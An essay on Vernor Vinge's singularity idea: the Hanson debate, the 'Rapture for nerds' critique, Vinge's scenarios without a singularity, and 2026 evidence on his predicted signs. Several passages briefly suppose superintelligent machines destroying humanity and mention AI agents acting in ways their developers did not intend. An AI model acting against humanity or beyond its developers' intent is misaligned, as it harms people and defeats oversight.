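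I think Hanson is right that humans differ from goldfish in kind, but being able to understand something in principle may not help much in practice. For example, nobody could use an explanation that took a thousand years to read. This problem has not arisen so far, since mathematicians have been able to check the major proofs that AI produced in 2026, but those systems are not superhuman in Vinge's sense.

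Finney defended a more modest kind of understanding, in which humans might predict a few things about superhumans that matter to us. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, yet it avoids large animals, which works fairly well against people who might catch it. The example offers limited comfort, because avoiding large animals does not protect a butterfly from insecticide.

Nick Bostrom suggested some of those predictions. He expected a superhuman intelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several such minds competed, he thought economics should explain some of their behaviour. He also thought a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it unless they made a serious mistake, so anyone who knew those values could predict a good deal about the world it would create. This last prediction depends on the makers avoiding such a mistake,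 and developers still have only imperfect methods for giving an AI the values they intend.

Bostrom added that if we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well. That is a good reason to hope Vinge was wrong, but it doesn't show that he was.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that prediction doesn't require certainty, only finding some futures more likely than others. Physics already rules some out. Signals almost certainly cannot travel faster than light, and no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Researchers noticed the second limit only in 1982, although it follows from physics known since the 1920s, so people could discover further limits on superhuman technology before it exists. Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could foresee its politics or economics, which are already hard to predict.

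These arguments refute the claim that everything beyond the singularity is unknowable, but they are weaker against the claim that people would fail to foresee what matters most to them. A chess player can be certain of losing to a strong computer without being able to predict any of its moves, and knowing the rules of chess does not help much in predicting them.

In his reply, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. He could now imagine a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but which drew on extraordinarily good intuition, with vast unconscious processes doing most of its thinking, much as they already do in us. In 1996 he had even written a scenario about life after the singularity, in which minds merge to solve a hard problem and then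 split into smaller ones. He would have had no basis for writing it if he had believed that nothing could be known about that time.

By 7 September, Hanson had accepted that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, and said he could hardly object to "qualitatively less understandable". He then pressed Vinge on timing, which he thought was their real disagreement. Most people would grant that our descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge thought it likely within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Vinge answered on 16 September by repeating his two-point definition. Hanson complained about how little Vinge was claiming and gave up trying to keep the discussion to Vinge's concept.

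## Is the singularity a religious hope, and did Vinge allow that he might be wrong?

Critics who call the singularity "the Rapture for nerds" are comparing it to a belief common among evangelical Christians, that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven at the end time and leave everyone else behind. The phrase became well known through Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, where a character uses it, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. A participant in the online discussion *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012) identified the speaker as Ellen Ngwethu, who is mocking the Outwarders, a faction of humans who uploaded their minds into computers. MacLeod may not have invented the phrase, since his friend, the novelist Charles Stross, recalled him saying that he had picked it up elsewhere.

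The novel supports the joke less than people who quote it tend to assume. The Outwarders took apart Jupiter's moon Ganymede, and viruses broadcast from Jupiter then shut down nearly every computer on Earth. Ellen leads the force that confines their descendants to Jupiter. Allbery (2023), in *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod*, calls her an anti-AI fanatic and points out that MacLeod gives readers reasons both to agree and to disagree with her. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, could not decide whether she was the saviour of the human race, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both. Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, wrote that the nerds in the book turned out to be right, because they got their Rapture and were still conscious afterwards.

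Ten years later, critics were using the joke as an argument. In the June 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum, Zorpette applied a variant, "the rapture of the geeks", to the hope of uploading one's consciousness and never facing death. Horgan ended his essay on the brain by crediting MacLeod with the phrase and calling the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He found the yearning for it understandable, but wanted scientists and engineers to work on problems such as poverty, nuclear proliferation and climate change instead. In the essay's opening, reposted in Integral Options' *IEEE Spectrum* (2008), Horgan, then 54 and with a bad knee, admitted that he would love to believe in the singularity himself.

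Stross blamed other novelists for the religious version. In remarks that Canavan (2008) reposted, he said that "a whole bunch of extra cruft" had gathered around Vinge's idea, until the singularity became a kind of magic that could do anything. In 2012, he and Cory Doctorow used the phrase "the rapture of the nerds" as the title of a comic novel. According to Publishers Weekly, posthumans in the novel dump digital junk on the people who stayed on Earth, and a Welsh potter has to serve on a jury that decides what is safe to keep. Doctorow described the book's attitude as ambivalence rather than contempt. Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater", and said he would find it rather cool if everyone went off to AI heaven tomorrow.

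### Prophecy, death and inquiry

People who call the singularity a religious hope may mean that it follows the pattern of a religious prophecy, that it satisfies a wish to escape death, or that believing in it stops people from thinking.

David Brin described the singularity's resemblance to prophecy in the 1998 discussion. He said people had long hoped to reach a higher state through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline, and that "techno-transcendentalism" offered knowledge and skill as another way. His examples of it included Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. He noticed that people with such dreams often felt contempt for contemporary society, which did not always treat nerds kindly.

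None of these movements delivered what its enthusiasts promised, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't show that the next such prediction is false. In 1940, someone who said that a single bomb would soon destroy a city would also have sounded like a prophet. Brin himself thought a singularity highly likely. He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that everyone was doomed without a rapid growth in wisdom, and he found that alternative "simply too awful to accept". His argument gives people a reason to want a singularity, but his own history shows how easily they mistake that for a reason to expect one.

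Kurzweil's singularity resembles a religious hope much more closely than Vinge's does. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) sums up Kurzweil's future as one without poverty, disease or want, in which nearly all-powerful machines satisfy every desire immediately. In an article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, Doctorow even compared Kurzweil's published advice on living long enough to benefit from that future to religious rules of conduct. He could not tell whether Kurzweil's belief system was spiritual or technological.

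Vinge's singularity has no saviour and no reward for the deserving. Vinge wrote to Brin that, unfortunately, it did not rule out "the destruction of humanity". He also described how this might happen if two states raced to build a military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to finish would win permanently, and took greater and greater risks in the final hours. Yet he also used religious language. In his 1996 scenario of life after the singularity, he wrote that the major players would be "as gods compared to us" and suggested that this might be the transcendence philosophers had always dreamed of.

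By 2010, journalists and friends were regularly asking Vinge about the "Rapture of the Nerds". In a talk that July, he replied that Digital Gaia, his route to the singularity through networks of tiny embedded computers, was closer to animism, the belief that spirits inhabit ordinary objects, than to any apocalypse (Vinge, 2010). He thought people could find religious analogies "in all directions" because technology had begun to touch on the deepest questions about the mind. This general point is stronger than the comparison with animism, which covers only one of his routes, because any technology that might create minds or postpone death will remind people of religion, whether or not it works.

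By 2018, Stross had less patience with the idea. In his talk that year, *dude you broke the future*, he said that "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion", and that he saw little evidence of humanlike, self-directed AI on the way. He expected tools that improve themselves and that people can't understand, but that are no more like our intelligence than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull. The comparison does little to weaken Vinge's argument, because a machine can meet his definition by surpassing people without resembling them, just as a 737 flies much faster and carries far more than a seagull.

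Zorpette made the charge about death most sharply, writing that believers predict their marvels "in a period so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting". The Wired editor Kevin Kelly has observed that people who predict a utopia always expect it before they die. Vinge fits the pattern fairly well, because he would have been about 60 at the start of the window he predicted and 85 at the end. But a forecaster who picks a date after his own death never has to answer for it. Vinge also wasn't quite looking forward to an endless life. He told the 1998 commentators that he could imagine living a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but that to live a million he would have to become something much greater than himself.

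Replying to Brin, Vinge wrote that he had probably got into the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that fit "some kind of inner needs". He added that any thinker who denies having such a bias is deceiving himself.

When people have a motive like this, their confidence should count for little, and others should judge the arguments on their merits. The motive does not make the belief false, since people who badly want a medicine to work are sometimes right that it does. The same applies to sceptics such as Hofstadter, who had found the late date he predicted comforting.

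Vinge saw a related danger in the comments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that the singularity was both good and close to inevitable. Vinge felt strongly drawn to this argument and took the feeling as a warning. Many of the most successful ideologies, he wrote, had paired "Good Thing" with "Inevitable Tide of Time", whether or not their claims were true. Marxism is one example. But he added that sometimes both claims are true, and that the remedy was to check the scenarios against events as they unfolded. Vinge himself had called the singularity unstoppable in 1993, but he had also warned about extinction.

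The most damaging charge, if it holds, is that the idea of the singularity stops inquiry, because a belief that nothing could count against deserves distrust. Anders Sandberg, one of the 1998 commentators, made this charge against the version of the singularity in which people become something wholly different and unknowable. In a passage that the writer Damien Broderick quoted in the discussion, Sandberg complained that many conversations end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about that world, just as believers end theirs with "It is the Will of God". He thought this also made people feel helpless. Nordmann later wrote that the idea had a similar effect on doubt: its "bold incredibility pushes aside incredulity".

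While disputing the claim that life after the singularity is unknowable, Hanson said that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse it, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge didn't quite do so, but he replied that he enjoyed such speculation himself and that, if the takeoff was soft, it would be "a matter of life and death" for people to engage in it. So although Vinge supplied the slogan, Sandberg's complaint applies more to some of Vinge's readers than to Vinge himself.

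### What if it does not happen?

Vinge lectured on how his prediction might fail, which prophets rarely do. He spoke on 15 February 2007 in San Francisco for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking on a scale of thousands of years. In his notes, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) admitted that the singularity makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition, so he spent the evening on futures without it.

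Vinge's scenarios without a singularity all begin with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which people never work out how to write the software. Ambitious projects that try to use faster hardware fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. The Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007) records that he pointed to earlier failures at the FBI, the US tax service and air traffic control. Customers then stop wanting faster chips that nobody can exploit, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends without reaching a physical barrier. Research on new materials also stagnates, partly because it depended on new generations of computers. People are left with superb entertainment and enormous databases, but no strong AI. Vinge imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes and asking where the singularity was.

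He described three ways in which history might go on from there:

- **A Return to MADness.** The name refers to mutually assured destruction, the policy of deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker. Environmental stress pushes nations back into a nuclear confrontation, which ends in a single "bad afternoon". The survivors dwindle to extinction. Vinge was sceptical of the best-known claims about nuclear winter, but thought people had forgotten how narrowly they got through the years from 1970 to 1990.
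- **The Golden Age.** Population falls peacefully and settles at around three billion, with a high standard of living everywhere. Vinge based his optimism on how quickly people begin to act wisely once they have hope, information and communication.
- **The Wheel of Time.** Civilisation collapses and recovers again and again, because even the best planning cannot prevent every disaster. The heroes are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover lost tools. He feared that this was much more plausible than the Golden Age, while conceding that almost nothing is known about how deep such collapses would be or how long they would last.

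Doctors learn which habits are dangerous by following thousands of people for decades, but we can't learn what endangers civilisations this way because we have only one to observe. Vinge therefore advised building self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which he called humanity's best hope for long-term survival. They would give us more civilisations to observe, and some would probably survive a disaster that destroyed the rest. He thought the existing space programme was a sham because lifting a kilogram into low orbit still cost $5,000 to $10,000, as it had in 1980. He urged people to reject any major plan for human spaceflight that did not first aim to cut this cost at least tenfold. He accepted that cheap access to space would be dangerous at first, because it comes close to being a weapon of mass destruction.

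Vinge also recommended research on longer lives. He argued that someone who expects to be alive in 500 years has a personal reason to care about that time, and would eventually remember a long past too. He replied to the objection that so many old people would deaden society by saying that nobody has yet met old people who are still young in body. Zorpette might have seen the fear of death here again, but Vinge was recommending longer lives for a world in which the singularity had not happened, and his argument about planning is sound whatever his motive.

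Even so, Vinge's notes include a warning to anyone who came across them out of context that he still regarded the singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". He ranked it first among the futures that avoid disaster, but did not say that it was more likely than disaster, or even more likely than not. The foundation's summary omits "non-catastrophic" and has him calling it the most likely outcome.

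He was more relaxed about the machines themselves that evening than he had been in 1998. He doubted they would exterminate humanity, because they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup that can function without a network. Vinge answered "About four hours" when asked how long machines might be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain.

In the 2010 talk, Vinge stood by his 1993 dates. He thought computing hardware was keeping up with Moravec's projections, and he felt he was watching an avalanche, not a trend, because so many separate research projects might lead to a singularity. But he told the AI researchers in his audience that if they fell short, the remaining problems would be "revelations in themselves".

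### The signs he named

Vinge's first sign concerns Murphy's Counterpoint, a rule that belongs to the Age of Failed Dreams. Under this rule, ten doublings make hardware about a thousand times as powerful but add only ten equal steps to what software can do. Vinge did not claim the rule was true, and he called his statement of it a bungle because he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

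That gap still makes the rule hard to test. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls by a similar small percentage each time the computing power used in training doubles. By that measure, progress from hardware alone is about as slow as the Counterpoint claims. Yet a slightly better predictor can be far more useful, for example if it writes programs that run where the older model's failed.

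The spectacular failures are easier to check. Vinge warned that some would also happen on the way to a singularity, so a few prove nothing, but in the Age of Failed Dreams large systems should become steadily harder to build. In 2026 at least some were becoming easier. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how the AI model Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved a program of about 535,000 lines to a different programming language in 11 days. Rewriting a program is easier than inventing one, because the old version shows what the new one should do. Even so, this is the kind of large, intricate job that Vinge expected to fail spectacularly in that scenario.

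His second sign, the move to unpredictable, more biological methods, has already appeared in the training of AI models. Vinge (2005) told a conference of computer professionals to expect programming to become an exercise in evolution, embryology, or "training/teaching". He also predicted that such software would waste far more computing power than the worst programs of 2005, and that the source of the waste would be hard to see. Today's models fit this prediction, since training them takes enormous amounts of computing power and even their developers cannot fully explain how they work.

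Vinge seems not to have foreseen that trained systems would write deterministic code, so that conventional software would flourish alongside them. He was also more comfortable with unpredictability than many engineers would be. He argued that people had trusted their lives to animals before, and that a biological approach might be more reliable than a conventional one in a large and complex system. His claim about reliability remains doubtful for AI agents, which still sometimes do things their developers neither intended nor expected.

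Vinge's third sign was "true, persistent technological unemployment", by which he meant that jobs would disappear without new ones appearing in other sectors. The evidence from 2026 studies is mixed and mostly concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that in the American jobs most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. The Banque de France (October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada, according to Head Topics (November 2026), found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that factors other than AI explain at least part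 of the decline.

The American and French figures do not yet show the unemployment Vinge had in mind. They could be its beginning, because employers can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss experienced staff. But young people could equally be moving into other work, which he expressly did not count. To find out, economists would have to follow the same young people for several years and see whether they find jobs elsewhere.
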